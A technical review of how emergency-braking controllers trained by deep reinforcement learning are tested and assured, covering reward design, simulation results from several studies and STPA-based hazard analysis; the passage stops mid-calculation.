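# Safety assurance of driving systems trained by deep reinforcement learning: the case of automatic emergency braking

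## What is automatic emergency braking, and what does deep reinforcement learning change?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) automatically applies a vehicle's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. In the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the term covers three functions: a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and added force if the driver brakes too weakly. About 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB.

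In most AEB systems, engineers wrote the rules for when to brake. Researchers have also tried training systems to make this decision by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a total reward. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Braking is a small task for DRL, with one obstacle ahead and a few seconds to act. But the controller has to work in situations that almost never occur in ordinary driving, and someone has to show beforehand that it will.

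### From sensor to brake

Cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) observe the road ahead. Software groups the raw measurements into objects and tracks each object from one measurement to the next to estimate its speed. A threat assessment then calculates whether the vehicle and the object will collide, and how soon. A decision rule turns the result into a command, which actuators convert into braking force.

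*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one such chain, built as an emergency channel for an experimental automated vehicle in Munich. The software keeps only the laser returns inside the corridor that the vehicle's body will sweep along its planned path. It groups these into objects, matches the objects across scans, and computes whether each will still be in the corridor when the vehicle arrives. It then outputs a yes or no to hard braking. In the paper's simulations, which run at ten scans a second, a pedestrian-sized object that enters the corridor from the side has a position but no valid motion estimate for its first two scans, so the braking rule must be able to act on position alone.

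Brakes add their own delay. Pan and colleagues model it as 0.2 seconds with no response, then 0.15 seconds in which the deceleration rises towards 7.5 m/s². Some designs also respond in stages. *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019) describes a system that first gives a warning, then brakes partially in several steps, then brakes fully. Working AEB is now common, but NHTSA's preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars showed systems struggling at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

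### When braking must begin

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left until contact if that speed stays constant. The stopping distance of a car at speed v with constant deceleration a is v²/(2a), because the car takes v/a seconds to stop and its average speed while braking is v/2.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 20 m from a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can deliver 8 m/s². The TTC is 20/13.9, or about 1.4 seconds. Stopping takes 13.9²/16, or about 12.1 m. That leaves 7.9 m, which the car covers in about 0.57 seconds. If the brakes take full effect within that time, the car avoids the crash. Later braking only lowers the impact speed. Engineers call this margin the time-to-brake. A related measure, the brake threat number, divides the deceleration the car needs to avoid the crash (here 4.8 m/s²)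 by the deceleration it has available. Here it is 0.6, and it reaches 1 when no margin remains.

Every delay in the chain uses up part of the same 0.57 seconds. A dead time of 0.2 seconds in the brakes leaves 0.37 seconds. Waiting for three consecutive scans to agree, as one of the conditions in the Munich system requires, takes another 0.2 seconds and leaves 0.17. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 24 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h even if it brakes immediately.

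The simplest AEB rule brakes when the time to collision (TTC) falls below a fixed threshold, usually 2 seconds according to *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021). No single threshold suits all speeds. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car with speed v and braking deceleration a must start braking by a TTC of v/(2a). At a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.08 seconds at 120 km/h. Full braking at a 2-second threshold would therefore stop the slower car almost 16 m short of the obstacle, but would start too late to stop the faster one in time. Some designs adjust the threshold to the conditions, for instance by raising it as the road's friction falls.

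### Two opposite errors

Automatic emergency braking can miss a threatened collision by braking too late, too weakly or not at all. It can also brake when no collision threatens, which is called false activation or phantom braking and can cause a crash if a driver behind does not expect it. Truck drivers have named overpass shadows and guardrails on bends as triggers, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a November 2026 article for the trucking trade. Some sensors are also known to have difficulty with steel plates over road works.

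Reducing late braking tends to increase unnecessary braking, and vice versa, because the sensor evidence improves as the car approaches the obstacle. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay put, and a faint radar echo may be a car or a manhole cover. Another scan helps to reduce the uncertainty, but a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) reports a study in which AEB avoided more pedestrian collisions when it acted at a higher time to collision (TTC) and with less internal delay. The review adds that too high a TTC threshold makes the system hypersensitive. Some systems also deliberately delay braking while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. Based on simulations of recorded crashes, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists this delay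 among the causes of braking too late, along with late detection and the TTC threshold.

The rarity of emergencies makes false activation a hard error to control. A system that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, nearly all of them on a road where nothing is about to happen. If one decision in a million were wrongly "brake", the car would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Asking for several scans in a row removes random noise, but a steel plate is still there on the next scan. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the usual compromise: designers tune AEB for an extremely small rate of false activations and accept more missed detections as the price. (The paper proposes a gentler and earlier kind of braking instead, so the contrast serves its argument, but the account of the compromise agrees with the other sources.)

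When NHTSA proposed tests in which the car may not touch the obstacle at all, carmakers argued that earlier braking would cause more false activations. Honda gave the example of a left-hand bend where a car parked on the right appears straight ahead. NHTSA replied that a system able to detect the shape of the road would not brake there. Better sensing can reduce both false activations and failures to brake in time, but no sensor measures what a pedestrian will do next. With any given set of sensors, changing the threshold for braking mostly reduces one error by increasing the other.

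### Learning to brake by trial and error

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used deep reinforcement learning because they thought written rules need a separate protocol for each kind of situation and cannot cover everything that happens on real roads. In their task, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian who may or may not cross. Every tenth of a second, the controller receives the *state*, which consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps. It then chooses an *action*, either no braking or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The simulator advances one step and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The run ends when the car stops, passes the pedestrian or hits them, or when the pedestrian reaches the other side, and then a new run begins.

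The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step, and it defines what training will produce. Here, it gives a small penalty for braking far from the pedestrian and a large penalty for a collision, larger still at high speed. The designers set the balance between missed braking and false activation when they choose the weights of these penalties.

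Training maximises the *discounted return*, which counts later rewards as well as the next one:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At ten decisions a second, the penalty for a crash 1.5 seconds ahead keeps 87 per cent of its weight if γ is 0.99, but only 23 per cent if γ is 0.9.

The *value function* Q(s, a) is the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the worked example, with 0.57 seconds in hand, "no braking" can still have as high a value as full braking. Half a second later it cannot. If the values are those of the best possible policy, they satisfy the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over what may happen:

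Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of an action now equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action a′. The system learns by acting, comparing the two sides of this equation, and correcting its value estimate Q by a fraction of the difference. A table could hold the values if there were only a few states, but speeds and distances vary continuously, so the deep Q-network (DQN) method uses a neural network instead. The network takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. To keep training stable, DQN trains on random samples from a memory of past steps and computes the right-hand side of the equation with a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

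DQN is a *value-based* method, which means that it learns Q and takes the action with the highest value. That works for four braking levels but not for a brake pressure that can take any value in a range. *Actor-critic* methods deal with continuous actions by training two kinds of network. The actor outputs the action itself, such as braking at 6.3 m/s², the critic estimates its value, and training adjusts the actor's weights to raise that estimate. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) works this way, but training also pushes the actor towards actions that the critic overrates. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) counters this by using the lower of two critics' estimates and updating the actor less often.

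### Which part is learned

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) treats an emergency brake as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. Machine learning can be used at different points in that loop. A learned perception component turns sensor data into a list of objects. It may miss a cyclist or report an object that is not there, but a written rule can still decide whether to brake. A learned controller takes the list of objects and outputs the braking command, as in the work of Chae and colleagues, where the simulator supplies the pedestrian's position with slight noise. An end-to-end system uses a single learned function to turn raw sensor data into the command, with no intermediate list of objects for an engineer to inspect. Evidence about one kind of system does not carry over to another. For example, a controller that never fails when given correct positions may still fail when given positions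 estimated from a real camera's images.

AEB normally assists a human driver. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) notes that the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose levels of automation are the common reference, treats it as a function limited to warnings and momentary help. In automated driving, the system itself does the driving. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that some of these vehicles have no pedal, and an actuator turns an electronic command into braking force. When AEB only assists, a failure to brake leaves an attentive driver no worse off than in a car without AEB, but a false activation adds a new danger. In automated driving, there is no driver to compensate for either error.

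### Why a learned controller is harder to assure

An engineer can tell from a threshold rule when the car will brake. For an object that will stay in the car's path, one condition in the Munich rule requires the necessary deceleration to reach the available deceleration and stay there for three scans. The engineer can then compute whether that is early enough at a given speed and gap.

A policy trained by DRL contains no explicit statement of its requirements. They are implicit in the reward function, which assigns a value to every outcome, including collisions. Suppose the reward function deducts 100 points for a collision and 1 point for an unnecessary stop. The policy with the highest expected reward then brakes only if the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 per cent, even though nobody wrote that level of risk into the requirements.

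Nobody can read the logic from the trained network, either. The network that Chae and colleagues trained is small by current standards, with 15 inputs, five hidden layers and 4 outputs, but it has about 23,000 weights, and no single weight represents a distance or a time.

The controller's actions also change the situations it meets next. Testers can evaluate a perception network on a fixed set of images because its answer to one image does not alter the next. But if a braking controller brakes slightly too gently, the gap a tenth of a second later will be shorter, perhaps one that training rarely covered. For this reason, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, argue that analysts should assess whole sequences of steps, since it is hard to judge whether a single action in a single state is "safe". A threshold rule's actions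 also affect the situations it meets next, but engineers can at least reason from the rule.

Safety engineers divide assurance into verification and validation. *Verification* checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* checks that the requirements and the system are adequate for real use. For example, Rueß and Burton take a set S of situations known to be safe and require that emergency braking which starts in S never leads out of it. Verification establishes that the system meets this requirement for a given S, while validation checks whether S matches the situations that occur on real roads.

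Both depend on the *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the makers intend the system to work. Pan and colleagues simulated their braking rule only at 3 to 30 km/h, so their results can't support claims about motorway driving. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Test results belong in it as evidence, but its writers must also explain why those tests, in that domain, are relevant to the claim.

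## How is an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, and how well does it do in tests?

Chae and colleagues trained and tested their braking controller entirely in PreScan, a commercial program that simulates vehicle dynamics. Their 2017 paper describes the scenario, the reward function and the network in enough detail for others to analyse the controller, which later safety studies have used as an example.

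### The simulated pedestrian and the reward

Each run begins with the car at a random speed between 10 and 60 km/h and a pedestrian standing at the roadside five seconds ahead, on the near or far side with equal probability. The pedestrian stays there in half of the training runs and crosses in the rest, at 2 to 4 m/s (between a very brisk walk and a run), starting when the car is 1.5 to 4 seconds away at its initial speed. In their results, Chae and colleagues call this interval the time to collision (TTC).

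The reward for each step is

r = −(αd² + β)Δv − (ηv² + λ)B

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, v is the car's speed, and Δv is the speed the car loses in that step. B is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The constants are α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100.

The first term penalises braking more heavily the farther the car is from the pedestrian. Full braking for a tenth of a second slows the car by 0.98 m/s, and the penalty for this is about 2.5 points at 50 m, 0.5 points at 20 m and 0.12 points at 5 m. Braking from 50 km/h to a complete stop, starting 20 m away, loses about 4 points in total. The second term penalises a collision by 100.1 points at 10 km/h and 102.8 at 60 km/h. Chae and colleagues made this penalty depend on speed so that the car would still slow down when it could no longer avoid a collision, but with these constants the speed changes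 the penalty by less than 3 per cent.

### Learning from rare collisions

Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, known as the temporal-difference error:

D = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

An older copy of the network computes Q⁻. At each update, the program draws 32 steps at random from a memory of 10,000 and changes the weights to reduce the sum of D² over those steps.

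This random draw works badly for collisions because each one occupies a single step at the end of a run. If a run lasts 40 steps and one run in a hundred ends in a collision, the memory holds two or three collision steps, and fewer than one batch in a hundred contains any. As the policy improves, collisions become rarer, so the network has even fewer examples of them to learn from.

Chae and colleagues added a second memory, which they call *trauma memory*, for up to 1,000 collision steps. Every update uses ten steps from it alongside the usual 32, so collisions make up almost a quarter of the training data even when the current policy rarely crashes. With trauma memory, the total reward per run settled after about 2,000 runs, whereas without it the reward kept fluctuating and the policy did not converge. The method can also distort the estimates, because when the same action in the same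 state only sometimes ends in a collision, training gives the collision more weight than its true frequency justifies.

### Results

Chae and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials with a crossing pedestrian at each of 16 TTC values from 0.9 to 3.9 seconds. No collisions occurred at 1.5 seconds or more. The collision rate was 0.74 per cent at 1.3 seconds, 18.85 per cent at 1.1 seconds and 61.29 per cent at 0.9 seconds. In most runs the car stopped about 5 m from the pedestrian. In one example it began to slow 20 m away, gently at first and then hard. When the pedestrian stayed at the roadside, the car always drove past without stopping.

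They also simulated the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. The car approached at nine speeds from 20 to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian crossing from the near side at 5 km/h or from the far side at 8 km/h. The car avoided a collision in every test. The TTC was 4 seconds throughout, which is the easiest value in the training range.

### Were the remaining collisions unavoidable?

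According to Chae and colleagues, the collisions below 1.5 seconds happened because the car was going too fast to stop even with full braking. They give no calculation for this, but their settings are enough to make one. When the pedestrian sets off, the car is v × TTC metres away. The simulator counts a collision if the car comes within 3 m of a crossing pedestrian. If full braking at 9.8 m/s² starts δ seconds after the pedestrian moves, the car stops in time when

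v²/19.6 ≤ v(TTC − δ) − 3

The left side is the stopping distance and the right side is the distance remaining to the 3 m line. The calculation assumes that the car has not braked before the pedestrian moves, that the brakes reach full force instantly, and that the test speeds are spread evenly from 10 to 60 km/h, as they were in training. The last two columns of the table, which are not from the paper, give the share of that speed range in which the car cannot stop in time.

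| TTC | Collisions in the trials | Unavoidable if braking starts at once | Unavoidable if braking starts after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 61.29% | 37% | 76% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% | 3% | 12% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The claim is plausible at 0.9 seconds, where the observed rate corresponds to a delay of about 0.07 seconds, less than the interval between two decisions. It is harder to accept at 1.1 seconds, because more than a third of those collisions happened at speeds from which a car that braked fully within 0.1 seconds would have stopped. Some lag in the simulated brakes could explain the difference, or the controller may have waited for a second position reading before it braked hard. In the second case, a better controller could have shortened the delay.

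At 1.3 seconds, a car at 60 km/h has 0.27 seconds to spare, but a car at 10 km/h has only 0.08, because it is 3.6 m from the pedestrian and almost at the 3 m line already. On these figures, the collisions at 1.3 seconds involved slow cars that stopped a little less than 3 m from the pedestrian, so high speed does not explain these results either. If only physical contact counted as a collision, immediate full braking would prevent every collision even at 0.9 seconds.

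The assumption that the car has not braked earlier matters most. The controller observes the pedestrian standing at the roadside for several seconds before the pedestrian sets off. At a TTC of 0.9 seconds, a car that had already slowed from 60 to 51 km/h when the pedestrian set off could still stop after a delay of 0.1 seconds. Training gave the controller no reason to slow down early, because no pedestrian in the training runs set off when the car was less than 1.5 seconds away, and one still standing by then was certain to stay. The situations in the trials at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 seconds therefore did not occur in training, and many of the collisions were unavoidable only because the controller had kept its speed until the pedestrian set off.

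Chae and colleagues did not test a written rule in their scenario, but we can use the same formula to calculate how one would perform. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds or more, a rule that brakes fully within 0.28 seconds of the pedestrian's first step would prevent every collision. The learned controller matched what such a rule could do and braked more gently at first, but the trials do not show that it prevented more collisions.

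### Watching the vehicle behind

Later researchers have looked for tasks where simple rules do worse. Chen, Gong and Yang (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance*, point out that most emergency brakes respond only to the vehicle ahead. A car that avoids that vehicle by braking hard may still cause a crash behind.

Chen and colleagues trained their controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It receives eight numbers: the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, and the speeds and accelerations of all three vehicles. The reward is 15 points for every step without a collision and −3,000 for a collision, so nothing in it discourages unnecessary braking. The training program varied the gaps, how the vehicle ahead braked and when it started braking. They repeated the training with 30 random seeds, and it converged after about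 400 runs.

The learned controller was tested against a written rule that brakes at 7.5 m/s² once the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 1.4 seconds. The vehicles travelled at 90 km/h with gaps of 16 m, and the leader suddenly braked at 3 m/s². The last vehicle was either a car or a truck, and the truck could brake at no more than 6 m/s². With the written rule, the middle car avoided the leader but was hit from behind. With the learned controller, it avoided both collisions. The controller braked sharply early on, which made the following vehicle's own emergency brake respond sooner. When a truck was behind, the controller also accelerated slightly at the end to leave it more room. A third scenario, with several learned controllers in a row, also ended without a collision. The paper plots these runs but gives no collision rate over many trials.

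The written rule was a weak baseline, however. In the published figures, it starts braking more than two seconds after the leader does, when the gap has shrunk to about 9 m. It then brakes much harder than the leader and harder than the truck can. If the middle car instead copied the leader's 3 m/s² braking a quarter of a second later, using information that the learned controller also receives, it would stop almost 10 m behind the leader. A truck following the 1.4-second rule would then come no closer to it than about 2 m. A better rule could therefore have solved the truck scenario too.

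A follow-up by the same group adds a method for correcting errors in the positions that a rear camera measures. Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, report success in 99 per cent of simulated motorway scenarios in which three vehicles slow down, compared with 36.77 per cent for a rule based on guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration. How much of this difference is due to learning depends on how well the best possible rule would do.

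### Sharing out the harm among three vehicles

*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) considers three vehicles that drive in a line and exchange data by radio. The first brakes as hard as it can, and the last does the same after a delay while the message reaches it. The controller decides how the middle vehicle should brake to reduce the total harm to all three.

Harm depends on the closing speed at impact. If vehicles of mass m₁ and m₂ collide at a closing speed u, the harm to the first is

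H₁ = u² × m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

The harm to the second vehicle has m₁ in the numerator, so the harm is greater for the lighter vehicle and the two values add up to u². Such a sum treats the people in the controlled vehicle the same as everyone else, so the policy may subject its own passengers to a harder impact if that reduces the harm to others by more.

The baseline is a formula from the group's earlier work. It calculates the total harm for every constant deceleration available to the middle vehicle and selects the deceleration that causes the least. Wang and colleagues compared this formula with policies that can vary the deceleration from moment to moment, which they trained by two methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single update can change the policy, which keeps training stable. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring.

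They then combined each policy with the formula. When the emergency message arrives, the program calculates the least harm possible with constant braking. It also simulates the learned policy in a model of the three vehicles and adds up the harm. The policy controls the brakes only if its predicted harm is no greater than the formula's. Within the model, the combination can never do worse than the formula. On a road, this guarantee would also require correct values for the vehicles' masses, braking capacities and radio delays.

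The main test used 10,000 random scenarios, with speeds of 18 to 22 m/s and gaps of only 5 to 10 m.

| Braking of the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.91% | 33.59 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.20% | 9.88 |
| Formula combined with SAC | 58.96% | 5.70 |
| Formula combined with PPO | 59.74% | 5.62 |

Maximum braking does badly because the middle vehicle brakes earlier and harder than the one behind it. Most of the reduction in harm comes from the formula, without any learning. The learned policies reduce the remaining harm by 42 to 43 per cent and prevent collisions in about a quarter of all scenarios. More than half of the scenarios still end in a collision, which is unsurprising with gaps of less than about half a second.

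In a separate test of 5,000 scenarios, Wang and colleagues used a PPO policy whose training had not yet converged. On its own, the policy had a lower collision rate than the formula (74.74 against 85.26 per cent) but caused more harm on average (12.23 against 9.85), so its collisions were more severe on average. Combining the policy with the formula lowered the collision rate to 59.9 per cent and the average harm to 7.36.

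This is the best evidence here that learning can improve on an engineered method, but some of the gain may come from the policy's greater freedom and not from learning. The formula was limited to a single deceleration, while the policy could change its deceleration at every step. In one scenario the PPO policy even accelerated before it braked. Wang and colleagues argue that standard optimisation methods struggle with the problem because harm jumps when vehicles touch. But only one vehicle has to be controlled, and the model fixes in advance how the other two brake, so a direct search over varying braking patterns may be feasible. Such a search would be a fairer comparison than the formula.

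### Written rules with imperfect sensors

Chen and colleagues (2024) and Wang and colleagues tested their rules in simple simulations that supplied positions and speeds with little or no error. Real sensors make a rule's task harder. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a written braking rule that engineers added to a learned driving system because the system lost most points by running into slower vehicles ahead. The rule used objects found by a camera-based detector. With its first settings, it triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded front collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing went wrong. The engineers tuned it further by replaying recorded detections. These replays show when the rule would have braked, but they can't show how many collisions the rule would have prevented, because the recorded car doesn't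 slow down in response.

These figures support the usual argument for learning, which *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) also makes, that noisy sensor readings and object-tracking errors make thresholds unreliable. A fair test would give a learned controller and a carefully tuned rule the same noisy inputs and count false activations as well as collisions. Recent studies of learned braking from camera images mostly compare one learned controller with another.

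### Braking from camera images

*Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah, 2026) trained a controller with PPO in the CARLA driving simulator. A parked vehicle hides part of a pedestrian crossing, and the controller operates the throttle and brake using images from a single camera. A second network labels each pixel with a category such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. During training, logical rules use these labels to set how much weight the reward gives to safety and to speed.

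In six settings with different amounts of traffic and concealment, the car hit something in 1 to 5 of 100 runs. Asodia and colleagues then removed two of the three safety rules from the reward, which covered pedestrians on the crossing and crossings hidden by vehicles. The retrained controller crashed in 89 to 98 per cent of runs. When they also removed two of the three rules that favour speed, the crash rate fell to between 6 and 21 per cent. The balance between safety and speed seems to have mattered more than any single safety rule. The study did not compare the controller with a written braking rule.

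An earlier study from the same group, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025), used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns from a fixed set of recorded driving without trying out its own actions. The group recorded 22,101 steps in CARLA, calculated a reward for each, and trained controllers by three methods. With the group's own reward labels, the most reliable method had a collision rate of 0 to 5 per cent. Conservative Q-learning, a more cautious method, had a rate of 0 to 3 per cent. But when a van hid the pedestrian completely and traffic was heavy, the cautious controller avoided collisions largely by not getting through, and it failed to finish 58 per cent of its runs in the time allowed.

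How a study counts successes matters just as much. Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 99.99 per cent in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller, a variant of the deep Q-network, uses radar and an estimate of the driver's drowsiness from heart signals. When the driver is drowsy, the simulator delays the controller's actions. In 30,000 seconds of testing, the car was closer than the safe distance for 0.9 seconds in total, always with a drowsy driver. This success rate is a share of driving time, so long uneventful stretches would raise it, whereas Chae and colleagues counted collisions per emergency. The study compared the controller only with three other versions of the deep Q-network.

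Some researchers use emergency braking only to test a new training method. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), the car always starts from the same point in CARLA with a target speed of 60 km/h, and a pedestrian always walks across from the same place at 1 m/s. A policy could therefore do well by learning how long after the start to brake, without learning to respond to pedestrians in general.

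Chae and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2024), Wang and colleagues, Hafidi and colleagues, and Asodia's group, in both of its CARLA studies, each tested their controllers in the same simulator they had used for training. Any error in how the simulator modelled brakes, sensors or pedestrians was therefore present in both training and testing, so a good score could not reveal it.

Asodia and colleagues (2025) tested the program that calculates rewards, but not the braking, on 1,315 samples of real images from an Audi dataset and compared its judgements with one person's. The person marked 318 samples as unsafe, and the program agreed on only 28.9 per cent of these. Of the 997 samples that the person considered safe, the program marked 235 as unsafe. Some of the disagreements were the person's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian almost hidden by a road sign. In another image, the program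 missed a pedestrian who was crossing the road in plain view, possibly because some of the pixels below the pedestrian's feet were road markings and not bare road. For that image, the reward function would have favoured driving faster.

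## What can go wrong in a learned emergency brake, and how are the hazards found?

Simulated trials measure how often a controller fails in situations that the testers have chosen, and a hazard analysis helps them choose those situations. Engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the commands and conditions that could cause it. Older methods such as fault tree analysis are mainly used to find component failures, but a learned brake can cause a crash even when the sensors, computer and brakes all work, because the policy has learned the wrong response to a situation.

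### Finding unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a controller, human or automatic, does not keep the system within safe limits. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps, and many later papers count the writing of requirements as a fifth:

1. Analysts list the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards that can lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, for example "the car is too close to a pedestrian". "Brake failure" is a possible cause of that hazard.
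2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. An emergency brake receives speeds and positions and sends commands to the brakes, which the driver can also operate.
3. They examine each command and ask in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They look for the reasons why each unsafe control action might occur, such as a faulty sensor or a design error. They also look for reasons why the brakes might not carry out a correct command.
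5. They write requirements that would prevent these scenarios or limit the harm.

A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for an emergency brake |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | It does not brake when a pedestrian is crossing ahead and the driver has not reacted |
| The controller gives the command | It brakes fully on a clear road with a truck close behind |
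| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts full braking 8 m from a pedestrian when the car needs 12 m to stop |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes at 20 km/h with the pedestrian still in the lane |

Braking too weakly belongs to the second type, since the controller gives the command but at the wrong strength. According to the *STPA Handbook*, these four types are provably complete, which means that every unsafe command fits somewhere in the table. But analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe, and the truck will be missing from the analysis if nobody thinks of it.

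The circumstances in an unsafe control action must describe the actual situation on the road, not what the controller perceives. For example, "the controller does not brake when a pedestrian is crossing" is an unsafe control action, and the camera losing the pedestrian is one of its causes. An analyst who writes down only that cause will overlook the others. STPA also assumes the worst case, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if an attentive driver would usually prevent the crash.

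### Including the training process

Most papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning analyse only the finished system in operation. Of the 31 that Qi, Dong and colleagues reviewed in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), only two also modelled the development process, and none looked inside the learned model. If a learned brake reacts too late, the original mistake may be in the reward function or the choice of training scenarios, and a diagram of the car on the road shows neither.

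The extended method, DeepSTPA, adds the developers and the layers of the neural network to the control structure. It treats the developers as controllers and their design decisions as control actions. They prepare the environment by writing the reward function and the simulated scenarios, then train the network, evaluate it and install it in the car. Inside the car's controller, the diagram shows how each layer of the network processes data and passes it on. Feedback runs back along the whole chain, so analysts can trace a fault on the road to an earlier decision.

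Qi and colleagues tried the method on the deep Q-network (DQN) brake of Chae and colleagues and named five unsafe control actions.

| | Where it arises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Preparing the environment | The developer writes an incomplete reward function |
| UCA-2 | Training | The developer chooses wrong hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) |
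| UCA-3 | Operation | The controller does not output the correct braking command |
| UCA-4 | Inside the network | A convolutional layer, which scans its input through a small window, extracts too little information |
| UCA-5 | Inside the network | The estimated highest Q-value differs from the true one |

Ordinary STPA would find UCA-3 easily, but it doesn't cover the first two. There is good evidence that both matter. Asodia and colleagues' controller crashed in most runs after they removed two safety rules from its reward, and Chae and colleagues' brake needed trauma memory to learn a stable policy.

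UCA-5 describes a weakness of any controller that picks the action with the highest estimated value. In the reward function of Chae and colleagues, a collision subtracts about 100 points, so a collision risk of 0.5 per cent lowers an action's value by only about half a point. An estimation error of the same size can offset that reduction and give "no braking" the highest estimated value. Picking the maximum makes such errors more likely to affect the decision, because it tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates.

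### From causes to requirements

For UCA-5, Qi and colleagues suggest four causes and a remedy for each. If the network generalises poorly, developers should add varied examples to the training data. If it tries too few alternatives to the actions it already rates highly, they should balance exploration against exploitation, for instance by having it occasionally choose a random action. If it needs too many training examples, they should use experience replay, which repeatedly trains it on stored past steps. If rewards are too rare to learn from, they should add intermediate rewards (reward shaping).

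This is sound general advice on reinforcement learning, but it makes poor safety requirements. The brake had already been trained with experience replay when it produced the collisions described in the previous section. Its reward also included a penalty at every braking step, so the feedback did not come only from rare collisions. None of the four remedies includes a limit that a tester could check. A usable requirement would be, for example, that the controller must command full braking within 0.1 seconds once a pedestrian is in the car's path and stopping requires a deceleration of more than 7 m/s².

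Some of the unsafe control actions also fit the method badly. UCA-3 omits the circumstances in which the command is wrong. UCA-5 is a cause of a wrong command, and the *STPA Handbook* warns against confusing causes with unsafe control actions. UCA-4 can't occur in this brake, because the network has no convolutional layers.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They support this with a table of their own ratings, in which STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively" but takes more time and is more difficult. They did not have separate teams analyse the same brake, or check whether the additional findings led to a safer brake. The table therefore adds little to the case for including training in the analysis, which is strong anyway.

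### A reward flaw in numbers

An incomplete or badly weighted reward function is the easiest of these problems to examine, because the formula is public. Chae and colleagues wanted the car to slow down even when a crash was unavoidable. The formula encourages this only if the benefit of braking outweighs the penalty for it. The calculations here use the constants from their paper but are not taken from it, and they leave out discounting.

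Suppose a collision is certain. The car is travelling at speed v, slows by a small amount Δv at distance d from the pedestrian, and then keeps its new speed. The penalty for braking is (0.001d² + 0.1)Δv. The collision penalty contains the term 0.01v², so slowing down reduces it by about 0.02vΔv. Braking therefore raises the total reward only if

0.02v > 0.001d² + 0.1

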